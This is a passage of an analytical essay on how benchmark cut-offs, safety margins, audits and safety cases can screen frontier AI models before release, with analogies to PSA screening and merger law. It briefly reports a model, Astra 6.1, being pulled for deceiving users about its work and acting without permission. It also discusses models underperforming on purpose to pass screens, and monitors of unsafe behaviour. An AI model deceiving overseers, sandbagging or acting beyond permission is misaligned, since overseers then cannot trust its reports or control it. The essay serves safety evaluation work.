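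Doctors reduced the harm mainly by changing what follows a positive result. According to a commentary from the medical publisher Universimed, greater use of magnetic resonance imaging, and of surveillance for low-grade cancers, has refined decisions about men with high PSA levels. Under surveillance, a doctor checks the cancer regularly and treats it only if it becomes more threatening. The trial's leader, Monique Roobol, wants to go further. In ecancer's *Long-term European study confirms PSA screening saves lives*, she describes combining PSA with imaging and genetic tools to find the cancers that matter and spare men treatment for the rest. The University of Gothenburg's *PSA screening reduces prostate cancer mortality in long-term European study* reports that researchers there are developing screening strategies with the same aim. Roobol and colleagues still regard the risks of overdiagnosis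 and unnecessary treatment as considerable.

A fuller assessment won't necessarily stop a screening result from hardening into a verdict. The biopsy correctly established that a man had cancer, but the decision to treat depended on whether the cancer would hurt him. Similarly, an AI company's excellent virologists might prove that Heron can guide a novice through a procedure, and its board might mistake this for proof that releasing Heron with safeguards would cause harm.

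Judging the screen itself took decades. After 16 years, the European researchers had counted one death prevented for every 628 men invited and every 18 diagnosed, a considerably worse balance of benefit and harm than at 23 years. AI evaluators have no group of 162,236 comparable models and can't wait 23 years. Doctors also have time to watch a prostate cancer, because it usually grows slowly, and if they get it wrong, most of the harm falls on the man who took the test. When an AI company clears a dangerous model, the harm falls on strangers and could come within weeks. Surveillance is therefore a weaker safeguard for AI, especially if the company has published the model's weights.

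### Market concentration in merger law

In US merger law, judges have openly made a screen decisive unless the companies can prove it wrong. The Clayton Act forbids mergers whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's 1963 decision in *U. S. v. Philadelphia Nat. Bank*, about two banks whose merger would have given them at least 30% of commercial banking in the Philadelphia area. The combined share of the area's two largest banks would have risen from 44% to 59%.

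The Court gave reasons that an AI regulator would recognise. Assessing a merger's effect on competition means making a prediction from complex and elusive economic data. Businesses need to know a merger's legal consequences with some confidence in order to plan, and an overly broad economic inquiry could defeat the purpose of the law. The Court therefore simplified the test. Judges must block a merger that gives one company an undue share of the market and significantly increases concentration, unless evidence clearly shows that it is unlikely to harm competition.

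In a footnote, the Court added that a share below 30% doesn't imply that a merger is lawful. A high share shifts the burden of proof to the companies, but the government can still prove its case by other means when the share is low. The EU's compute threshold is roughly similar, since the Commission can still designate a model that falls below it.

The banks failed to overcome the presumption. Their officers testified that competition was vigorous and would remain so, but the Court gave their testimony little weight because the officers offered no concrete reasons. The banks also pointed to 40 other banks that unhappy customers could turn to. The Court replied that customers have alternatives in every case short of monopoly, and that only one new bank had opened in the area in ten years.

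For a time, courts treated the presumption almost as a verdict. In the Von's Grocery case of 1966, the Court blocked a merger between two Los Angeles grocery chains that together had about 7.5% of the market. Such decisions probably prevented some mergers that would have lowered costs or improved service, but nobody can observe a merger that never happened, so there is no figure comparable to the PSA trial's. The Court corrected the problem by letting companies rebut the presumption. In the General Dynamics case of 1974, it allowed a coal merger despite the companies' large shares of past sales, because one of them had already committed most of its reserves and would be a weaker competitor in future.

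Agencies now measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of every company's percentage share. Suppose a market has six companies with shares of 25, 20, 20, 15, 10 and 10%. Its index is

25² + 20² + 20² + 15² + 10² + 10² = 1,850.

If the two smallest merge, their contribution rises from 200 to 20² = 400, and the index reaches 2,050. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), the 2010 guidelines presumed a merger illegal if it took the index above 2,500 and raised it by more than 200. The 2023 guidelines lowered these thresholds to 1,800 and 100. This hypothetical merger would therefore not have been presumed illegal in 2022 but would be now, though nothing about the companies has changed. Another presumption covers mergers that create a market share above 30% and raise the index by more than 100. According to the National Law Review,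 companies may rebut these presumptions with evidence suited to the kind of threat the merger poses.

Covington's *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2025) notes that the current figures return to levels in the 1992 guidelines, so they haven't become steadily stricter. They have also outlasted the administration that adopted them. MLex's *US FTC Chairman Ferguson announces 2023 federal merger guidelines will remain* reports that Andrew Ferguson, the Federal Trade Commission's chairman, announced that the guidelines would remain in force.

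Hovenkamp (2024), in *The 2023 Merger Guidelines*, describes another way a cut-off can become fixed. He welcomes much of what the guidelines say but objects that they tend to treat empirical questions as questions of law, which helps to protect them from revision. Economists can study how much a given level of concentration harms customers and change their minds, but new data matter less once an agency supports its answer by citing an old judgment. A compute threshold in a statute has the same weakness if officials defend it by citing the statute.

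Most merger review happens before a case reaches court. Mondaq's *Latest Annual HSR Report Highlights Continuity And Divergence Under Second Trump Administration* reports that companies notified the agencies of about 2,000 deals in fiscal year 2025. The agencies opened an initial investigation into about 9.7% of them and issued 41 "second requests" (about 2.1%), the demands for documents that begin a full inquiry. They took 18 enforcement actions, several of which ended in settlements or changes to the deal. Moving a deal to the next stage did not amount to finding it illegal.

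In July, the Justice Department revived a procedure that adds a screen within the full inquiry. Legal 500's *US M&A Activity* (2026) explains that companies can first hand over a smaller set of priority documents. Officials can then close the case, narrow the request or demand all the documents. This saves months when one issue settles the matter, but the screen could become the final verdict if officials got used to closing cases at that point.

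A presumption works only if somebody tests the reasons given for setting it aside. When the hospital system OhioHealth tried to buy the financially troubled Fairfield Medical Center, Federal Trade Commission staff questioned whether Fairfield had looked hard enough for other buyers. Fairfield searched again, attracted several and joined Adena Health, which had no hospital in the area. In merger cases, an agency can challenge the companies before an independent judge, and courts can order a completed merger undone. An AI company that claims its model is harmless despite a high score seldom faces such a challenge. It usually runs the test, interprets the result and decides on the release itself.

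The measurements also differ. Lawyers may argue for months over a market's boundaries, but sales figures exist, and companies can't easily hide their customers. A model's dangerous ability may appear only after the right prompting, so a company trying to rebut a danger screen must prove that the model lacks the ability, which is harder than proving that a rival has coal to sell.

### The case for letting a screen bind

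Lawyers have long debated when a fixed cut-off is better than case-by-case judgement. They call a speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court decides what a standard requires afterwards. Rules usually take more effort to create, but standards take more effort to use because each person and each judge has to work out what the standard means.

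A rule therefore pays when it will apply to many cases. Let R be the extra cost of creating it, s the cost of judging one model under a standard, and r the cost of applying the rule to one model. Over n models, the rule is cheaper if

n × (s − r) > R.

Suppose a full assessment costs 1 unit, a benchmark run costs 0.05, and developing a benchmark good enough to serve as a rule costs 20. The rule is cheaper once the company has 22 models to judge. It would also let a developer know in advance what it must do. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to act as the law intends when they can cheaply find out how it applies to them. The first US merger guidelines, issued in 1968, gave companies this kind of notice by using market shares to specify which mergers the government would challenge. PYMNTS's *Two Bridges Too Far* praises them for this as a model of the rule of law.

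A binding rule also protects decision-makers from their own bias towards release. By the time a model scores 76%, its developer has spent heavily on training it and may have promised it to customers. Staff who look for reasons to doubt the test will find some, since every test has faults. If the company has agreed beforehand that 70% means no release, those doubts don't change the decision. Anthropic's experience offers some support for this, since it dropped its threshold for entry-level AI research two weeks after clearing Opus 4.6. Its reasons may have been good, but a company free to judge each case can always find reasons for the decision it prefers.

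Against this stands the cost of a fixed rule's mistakes. Any rule covers some harmless cases and misses some harmful ones. If e is the average cost per model of the extra errors that the rule makes, it pays only if

n × (s − r − e) > R.

If e is 0.5 units, the company in the example needs 45 models instead of 22 to justify the rule. If e is 5 units, the rule loses money on every model. For a danger such as a pandemic, a very small rate of false negatives would push e that high.

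Rules can still be detailed. Kaplow separates the choice between rules and standards from the question of how detailed a law should be. "Clear any model that scores below 70%" is a rule, and so is "clear any model that scores below 55% with search tools, after further training, on a benchmark less than six months old". The longer rule takes more work to write and apply but leads to fewer errors. It also leaves a developer less room to choose favourable conditions. Researchers used that kind of freedom to get round the 0.05 cut-off without breaking it.

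The argument about temptation applies much better to positive results than to negative ones. A developer that wants to release its model is tempted to explain away a high score, so making the score binding, at least until experts have examined the model, counters that temptation. A low score needs no such safeguard, and making it binding stops the one person who might object, such as the virologist with a doubt about Heron. The Supreme Court avoided this mistake in its footnote on shares below 30%.

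Even when a rule is binding only for positive results, how well it works depends on who can change it. The commitment is weak if the developer can rewrite its own threshold the week before a decision. Letting only a legislature change the threshold makes the commitment strong, but a cut-off that better algorithms have made obsolete may then stay in force for years.

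## How can a screen be designed to lead into fuller analysis?

A company first has to choose a cut-off. A lower cut-off means fewer misses but more false alarms, so the best choice depends on how much worse it is to miss a dangerous model than to examine a harmless one.

In this invented example, a company has 200 models, 10 of them dangerous, and knows each model's score on a test. A full assessment is always right and counts as a loss of 1 unit. Releasing a dangerous model without one counts as a loss of 100 units.

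| Cut-off | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models flagged | Full assessments | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3 | 4 | 11 | 311 |
| 50 | 1 | 17 | 26 | 126 |
| 40 | 0 | 48 | 58 | 58 |
| 30 | 0 | 95 | 105 | 105 |

A cut-off of 40 gives the lowest total, even though more than four in five of the models it flags are harmless. If a missed danger counted for only 10 units, the totals for the first three rows would be 41, 36 and 58, and the company would do better with a cut-off of 50.

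### A safety margin

No AI company can fill in that table, because nobody has ten models known to be dangerous. But a company can estimate a safety margin with less information. Suppose a model becomes dangerous once it can score 60 with the best available tools. New tools and prompts raise scores by 2 points a month, the company tests every six months, and its weak elicitation hides 8 points. A model could then gain 12 points before its next test, on top of the 8 that the last test failed to bring out. The cut-off therefore belongs at

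60 − (2 × 6) − 8 = 40.

These numbers are invented, and a real company would know some of them better than others. It chooses the six months itself, and it can estimate the monthly gain by retesting older models. The 60 is harder to establish because connecting a score with real help takes human trials, and few have been done. The 8 is the hardest to know because it measures an ability that the evaluators failed to find. Better prompts can prove that the gap was at least 8 points, but they can't rule out a larger one.

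The gap can be far larger. Better supporting software raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on one hacking test from 5% to 71%, a gap of 66 points. The formula then gives a cut-off of −18, so no score is low enough to clear a model. A company in that position should improve its elicitation before using the test as a screen.

More frequent tests allow a higher cut-off. With tests every three months, it would rise to 46, and fewer harmless models would go to the experts. But if the score is a percentage of 300 questions, a company that wants to be 95% sure has to lower the cut-off by nearly 5 more points to allow for random error.

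The formula also treats every point as equal. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* finds this doubtful because a small increase in a benchmark score can reflect a large increase in capability, or the opposite. A 20-point margin might cover a year of progress on one part of the scale and a month on another. The test also needs tasks well beyond the cut-off. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR couldn't easily tell how far Claude Opus 4.6's abilities extended, because the model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks.

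### What experts want from thresholds

A cut-off only sorts the models, so a company also needs rules for what happens next. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked 166 experts from government, business, universities and civil society about such rules in autumn 2024. The experts rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

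| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Developers should check at regular intervals whether a system exceeds a threshold | 1.41 |
| Accredited third parties should verify whether a system exceeds a threshold | 1.28 |
| Nobody should use training compute alone to determine that a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
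| Different purposes need different thresholds | 1.13 |
| A developer should prepare a safety case if its system exceeds a capability threshold | 0.97 |

The experts were evenly balanced on whether a risk threshold should work as a strict decision rule, such as a ban on releasing any system above it (average 0.00). They agreed much more strongly that a system above a threshold needs further scrutiny before release (average 1.49).

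These are opinions about good design and don't show that any of the safeguards work. The survey also had no direct question about whether thresholds are a suitable tool, and Schuett and colleagues warn that its questions may have implied that thresholds are suitable.

### Two cut-offs with a zone between them

With a single cut-off, one question on a quiz can decide whether an expert ever looks at a model. A company can avoid this by setting two cut-offs and requiring an expert to judge any score between them. The company that trained Heron could have kept its upper cut-off at 70% and added a lower one at 55%. Heron scored 64%, so a virologist, rather than a manager alone, would have had to examine the result and decide whether to start a full assessment.

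The survey gives this idea some indirect support. Respondents favoured one threshold above which a risk is unacceptable and another below which it is broadly acceptable. Between the two, they wanted developers to add safeguards unless the cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit (0.90). Their answers concerned estimated risks, though, and a test score is a much less direct indicator of real harm.

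If the experts' judgement becomes a formality and they clear every model in the zone, the company is back to a single cut-off at 70%. It could guard against this by letting any one expert send a model to full assessment without persuading the others, and by publishing how many models in the zone are sent. As models improve, more of them may fall in the zone. The company will then be tempted to raise the lower cut-off to save its experts' time, although the models haven't become any safer.

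### Positives that start precautions, and negatives that expire

A score above the upper cut-off should trigger precautions automatically, so that the developer has no chance to explain it away. The full assessment can then justify lifting or tightening them. OpenAI followed this order with Astra, restricting the model on a preliminary finding and confirming that finding after further evaluations. The EU's compute threshold also allows revision, although the provider has to prove its case.

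The usual failure is that nobody comes back to the question, as happened with Claude Opus 4. A deadline for the full assessment would help, as long as the precautions stay in force if the assessors miss it. Otherwise, a company could get rid of the precautions by waiting.

A company may also loosen the precautions for reasons unrelated to the model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that overall risk doesn't increase. A rival's release may change how much harm a safeguard can prevent, but it isn't evidence of what OpenAI's own model can do. The company should record its assessment of the model's capabilities separately from its assessment of how much harm the safeguards can prevent.

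Negative results need an expiry date. With the invented numbers above, a model that scores s will reach the danger level after

(60 − 8 − s) ÷ 2 months.

A score of 40 therefore clears a model for six months, and a score of 20 clears it for 16 months. A model at 50 would be cleared for only one month, which is another reason to send it to the experts now. Some events should end a clearance early, such as further training or a new tool that gives the model access to a laboratory's protocols. The experts in the survey wanted new checks whenever a developer releases a new version (1.30) and after deployment (1.04).

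OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on tasks for long periods. By continuing to observe the model during limited internal use, staff found new kinds of failure that the existing evaluations had not detected. OpenAI suspended access and used what it had learned to build new evaluations. These were failures of behaviour, so the case doesn't show that a capability screen had missed a dangerous skill. But repeating the original tests would probably have missed the same failures again.

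Setting an expiry date on a clearance fails in a similar way if the company renews it by rerunning the old test with the old prompts. Each renewal should use the best elicitation methods then available. Expiry does little for a model whose weights are public, because the developer can't recall the copies.

### Written reasons and separate decisions

A developer that stops testing after the screen should have to write down why. Heron's record might have read: "Scored 64% without search tools. Cleared until 1 March, or until users connect it to such tools." Under the first condition, someone would have had to reopen the case in March. Under the second, someone would have had to reopen it as soon as users connected Heron to search tools, two months after release. The record should also name the person who decided and include any expert's objection, so that neither gets lost when someone summarizes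 it.

Such records can become boilerplate. They are more useful if the company decides before the test what each result will mean, because it is easy to find a reason for clearing a model once the score is known. Investigators also need the original data. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends storing transcripts of AI agents' work in tamper-proof form. The recommendation is for investigating incidents during training, but storing screening transcripts the same way would let an outsider check whether a low score came from inability, a refusal or a broken tool.

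A company should also use a separate threshold for each decision. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a High threshold for release and a Critical threshold for development, so a model can be too dangerous to release without safeguards but safe enough to keep training. With one threshold for both decisions, the company would have to stop training too early or start protecting the public too late.

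Some release decisions need evidence that capability tests don't provide. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because of how the model behaved. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, it was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. A test of hacking skill or biological knowledge could not have settled whether to release it.

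Separate thresholds give less protection if the same test measures them all. If weak prompts lower a model's score by 20 points, that error may make the model appear to be below both the High and Critical thresholds.

### Outside evaluators

Someone other than the developer should check how it used the screen. The survey's respondents trusted accredited third parties (1.28) more than government bodies (0.89) or the companies themselves (0.79) to verify whether a system exceeds a threshold. Respondents from the private sector were less supportive of having a company notify an independent public body when it exceeds a capability threshold, averaging 0.5 compared with 1.33 for everyone else.

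An outside evaluator can fail for practical reasons, such as the short time the UK AI Security Institute had with Claude Opus 4.6, or the approval METR needed from OpenAI before publishing on GPT-5.6 Sol. For an independent check to be useful, evaluators need enough time, a version of the model that rarely refuses, and the freedom to publish an unwelcome result. They should also be able to choose some of the cleared models to examine. If the developer chooses, evaluators may see only flagged models, and then they can't find the screen's false negatives.

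The companies have said they are open to more outside involvement. Sam Altman wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI was "excited by ideas like independent auditors", according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027. This body could get them to use the same tests, which would make their results easier to compare. But unless outsiders had real power in it, a body run by the companies would have the conflict of interest that worried the survey's respondents.

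### Safety cases

When a screen is used alone, a low score is enough for release, but in a safety case it is only one piece of evidence in a longer argument. Other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases.

OpenAI said in November 2026 that it had introduced safety cases. Altman said the company writes them before any major reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model meaningfully more capable. Most screening happens later, once a model exists.

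The guidelines OpenAI published in September cover reinforcement learning and, The Indian Express notes, don't extend to internal or public deployment. OpenAI acknowledges that safety cases are difficult to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexities emerge at each level of capability. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) find that safety cases for frontier AI differ significantly from established methods in other industries, and want to rebuild them on those methods. Mowshowitz doubts OpenAI's plan would be enough but thinks that, fully implemented, it would be far better than current practice.

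A safety case can also hide how much depends on a screen. Suppose the argument that a model is harmless needs five assumptions, for instance that the test covers the likely attacks and that the model didn't underperform on purpose. If each is 95% likely to be true and they are independent, all five hold with probability

0.95⁵ ≈ 77%.

Each assumption looks solid by itself, but the argument fails nearly one time in four. A reviewer should therefore ask how likely the whole argument is to hold. The reviewer should also be someone who didn't write the case, since an author who has to justify a release will tend to look for supporting evidence.

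### Auditing the models that a screen clears

None of these rules shows how many dangerous models a screen clears. To find out, a company has to give the full assessment to a random sample of the models with negative results.

If the company audits 20 cleared models and finds none dangerous, that may seem reassuring. But let m be the share of cleared models that are dangerous. The chance that all 20 turn out harmless is (1 − m)²⁰, assuming that the full assessment is always right. This chance drops to 5% when

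m = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%.

At 95% confidence, as many as one in seven cleared models could still be dangerous. If an audit of n cleared models finds none dangerous, this upper bound is roughly 3/n, so a company would have to assess about 300 models to bring it down to 1%. At three weeks each, that would take one team of virologists more than 17 years.

There are too few frontier models for this check to work alone. Suppose a company has cleared 40 models, four of which are dangerous. A random audit of 20 would miss all four 5.3% of the time, just above the usual 5% limit, so an audit that found nothing could not rule out four dangerous models among the other 20. Fifteen companies that audited 20 models each could pool their results to reach 300 audits, but only if they used the same screen on similar models. By the time they finished, the screen would probably be out of date.

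A small audit can still be useful if the company chooses the models deliberately. It could pick those that scored just under the cut-off, or those with unusual training data, such as Heron's viral genomes. The results wouldn't give a general miss rate, because these models aren't typical. But testing them is more likely to expose a fault, and a single dangerous model among them would show that the cut-off or the test had to change.

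The company can also test its screen on models that experts have already judged dangerous. It could rerun the screen with weaker prompts, or after training the models to underperform, and see how often they pass. This would show which kinds of concealment defeat the screen, though not how common they are in practice.

### Do these steps make screening as costly as full assessment?

A screen with two cut-offs, repeat tests, written records and audits costs more than a single benchmark run. How much more depends mainly on how many models go to the experts. The table gives an invented example for a company that handles 100 models a year, most of them small updates. A full assessment again costs 1 unit.

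| Step | Models | Cost per model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen, twice a year | 100 | 0.10 | 10 |
| Written record | 100 | 0.02 | 2 |
| Expert judgement in the middle zone | 20 | 0.20 | 4 |
| Full assessment of flagged models | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Audit of cleared models | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| All steps | | | 31 |

A single screen followed by the same 10 full assessments would cost 15 units, so the safeguards roughly double the cost. Fully assessing all 100 models would cost 100 units, more than three times as much as screening with the safeguards. If the other costs stayed the same, screening with the safeguards would remain cheaper until the company had to fully assess nearly 80 of the 100 models.

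The objection is stronger for a company's most capable models. If nearly all of them score above the cut-off, the screen saves almost no work, and the company might as well go straight to the fuller analysis. It can still use the screen for minor updates and smaller models.

Delay is another drawback. OpenAI admits that its new requirements slow its releases, and The Free Press Journal quotes Altman as saying that slower progress will be "well worth this cost". A company also loses some of the predictability that makes fixed rules attractive, but it can still decide in advance on the cut-offs, the deadlines and the people responsible, and leave only the experts' conclusion open.

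### Could perplexity be a shared screen?

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki proposed industry-wide limits on perplexity, a measure on which a lower figure means better predictions. Developers would commit not to cross the limits until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour better. This would give all developers the same screen, and one that is easy to run.

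Eight days later, Altman and Greg Brockman supported the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and wanted to use it "alongside other evaluations". To go beyond the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show monitorability, meaning that monitors can reliably detect unsafe behaviour from the model's reasoning and actions.

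Pachocki gave figures for log-perplexity, the logarithm of perplexity, measured on OpenAI's internal code.

| Log-perplexity | What OpenAI observed or expects |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
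| About 0.68 to 0.70 | Further major abilities, of a kind that OpenAI can't predict |

With natural logarithms, a fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the model's uncertainty about each token dropped from the equivalent of 2.7 equally likely choices to 2.1.

The case for screening with perplexity is that it has stayed informative from GPT-2 to the latest models, while benchmarks become less informative as models improve. It can also give a warning before anyone knows which ability to test for. Unlike training compute, it reflects better algorithms, because a developer that reaches the same predictions with fewer operations gets the same perplexity. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, made this point in a reaction collected by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, called perplexity a natural metric for setting limits.

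Perplexity reflects only the first stage of training. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's own perplexity figures changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from later training and reasoning. In the same period, OpenAI first treated one of its systems as High in biology. A screen based only on perplexity would have rated the models of late 2025 as close to GPT-4 and might have cleared them all. A developer could also stay within the screen's limit by spending less on the first stage of training and more on reinforcement learning.

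A low perplexity doesn't prove accuracy either, as Google DeepMind researchers caution in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove mathematically that perplexity can be unsuitable for choosing between models. One reason is that it depends on a model's confidence as well as its correctness. In an invented test of ten predictions with two options each, model A favours the right answer nine times, giving it a probability of 0.6, and gives it 0.4 the other time. Model B favours the right answer only eight times, but gives it a probability of 0.9 each time, and 0.2 in the other two cases. A's average loss is 0.55 and B's is 0.41, so B has the lower perplexity even though it is right less often.

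**Where to put the limit.** In the table, certain abilities seem to have appeared at certain values, but Pachocki concedes nobody could have known this beforehand. The safety margin is also hard to calculate. Part of any text is unpredictable, so log-perplexity has a floor above zero, and nobody knows where it is. If the floor is 0.6, a fall from 0.76 to 0.69 removes 44% of the error that a model could still correct. If the floor is 0.5, the same fall removes 27%. Pachocki expects smaller gains to bring larger leaps in ability as models approach the floor, so a fixed margin would protect less and less.

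**Comparing companies.** Microsoft has published a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to that of the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. The two figures are directly comparable because Microsoft divides text into tokens in the same way as OpenAI and had permission to use its test data. Other companies would need a common unit. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggested bits per byte:

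bits per byte = log-perplexity ÷ (average bytes per token × ln 2).

A model with a log-perplexity of 0.8 and four bytes per token scores about 0.29. A model with a log-perplexity of 0.6 and three bytes per token gets the same score, although it looks much better on log-perplexity alone. The conversion removes the effect of token size, but companies would still need shared test data that none of them had used in training.

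The effect of the proposal would depend on how perplexity and the "other evaluations" fit together. Suppose perplexity flags 60% of dangerous models, capability tests flag 90%, and their errors are independent. If either result is enough to start a full inquiry, the two measures together flag

1 − (0.4 × 0.1) = 96%.

If a model has to be positive on both, the two tests together flag only 0.6 × 0.9 = 54%, so adding perplexity makes the screen worse. OpenAI's posts don't include which rule would apply. Altman and Brockman accept that interpreting the standards will require some judgement. According to PYMNTS, Pachocki set neither a first limit nor a date for one.
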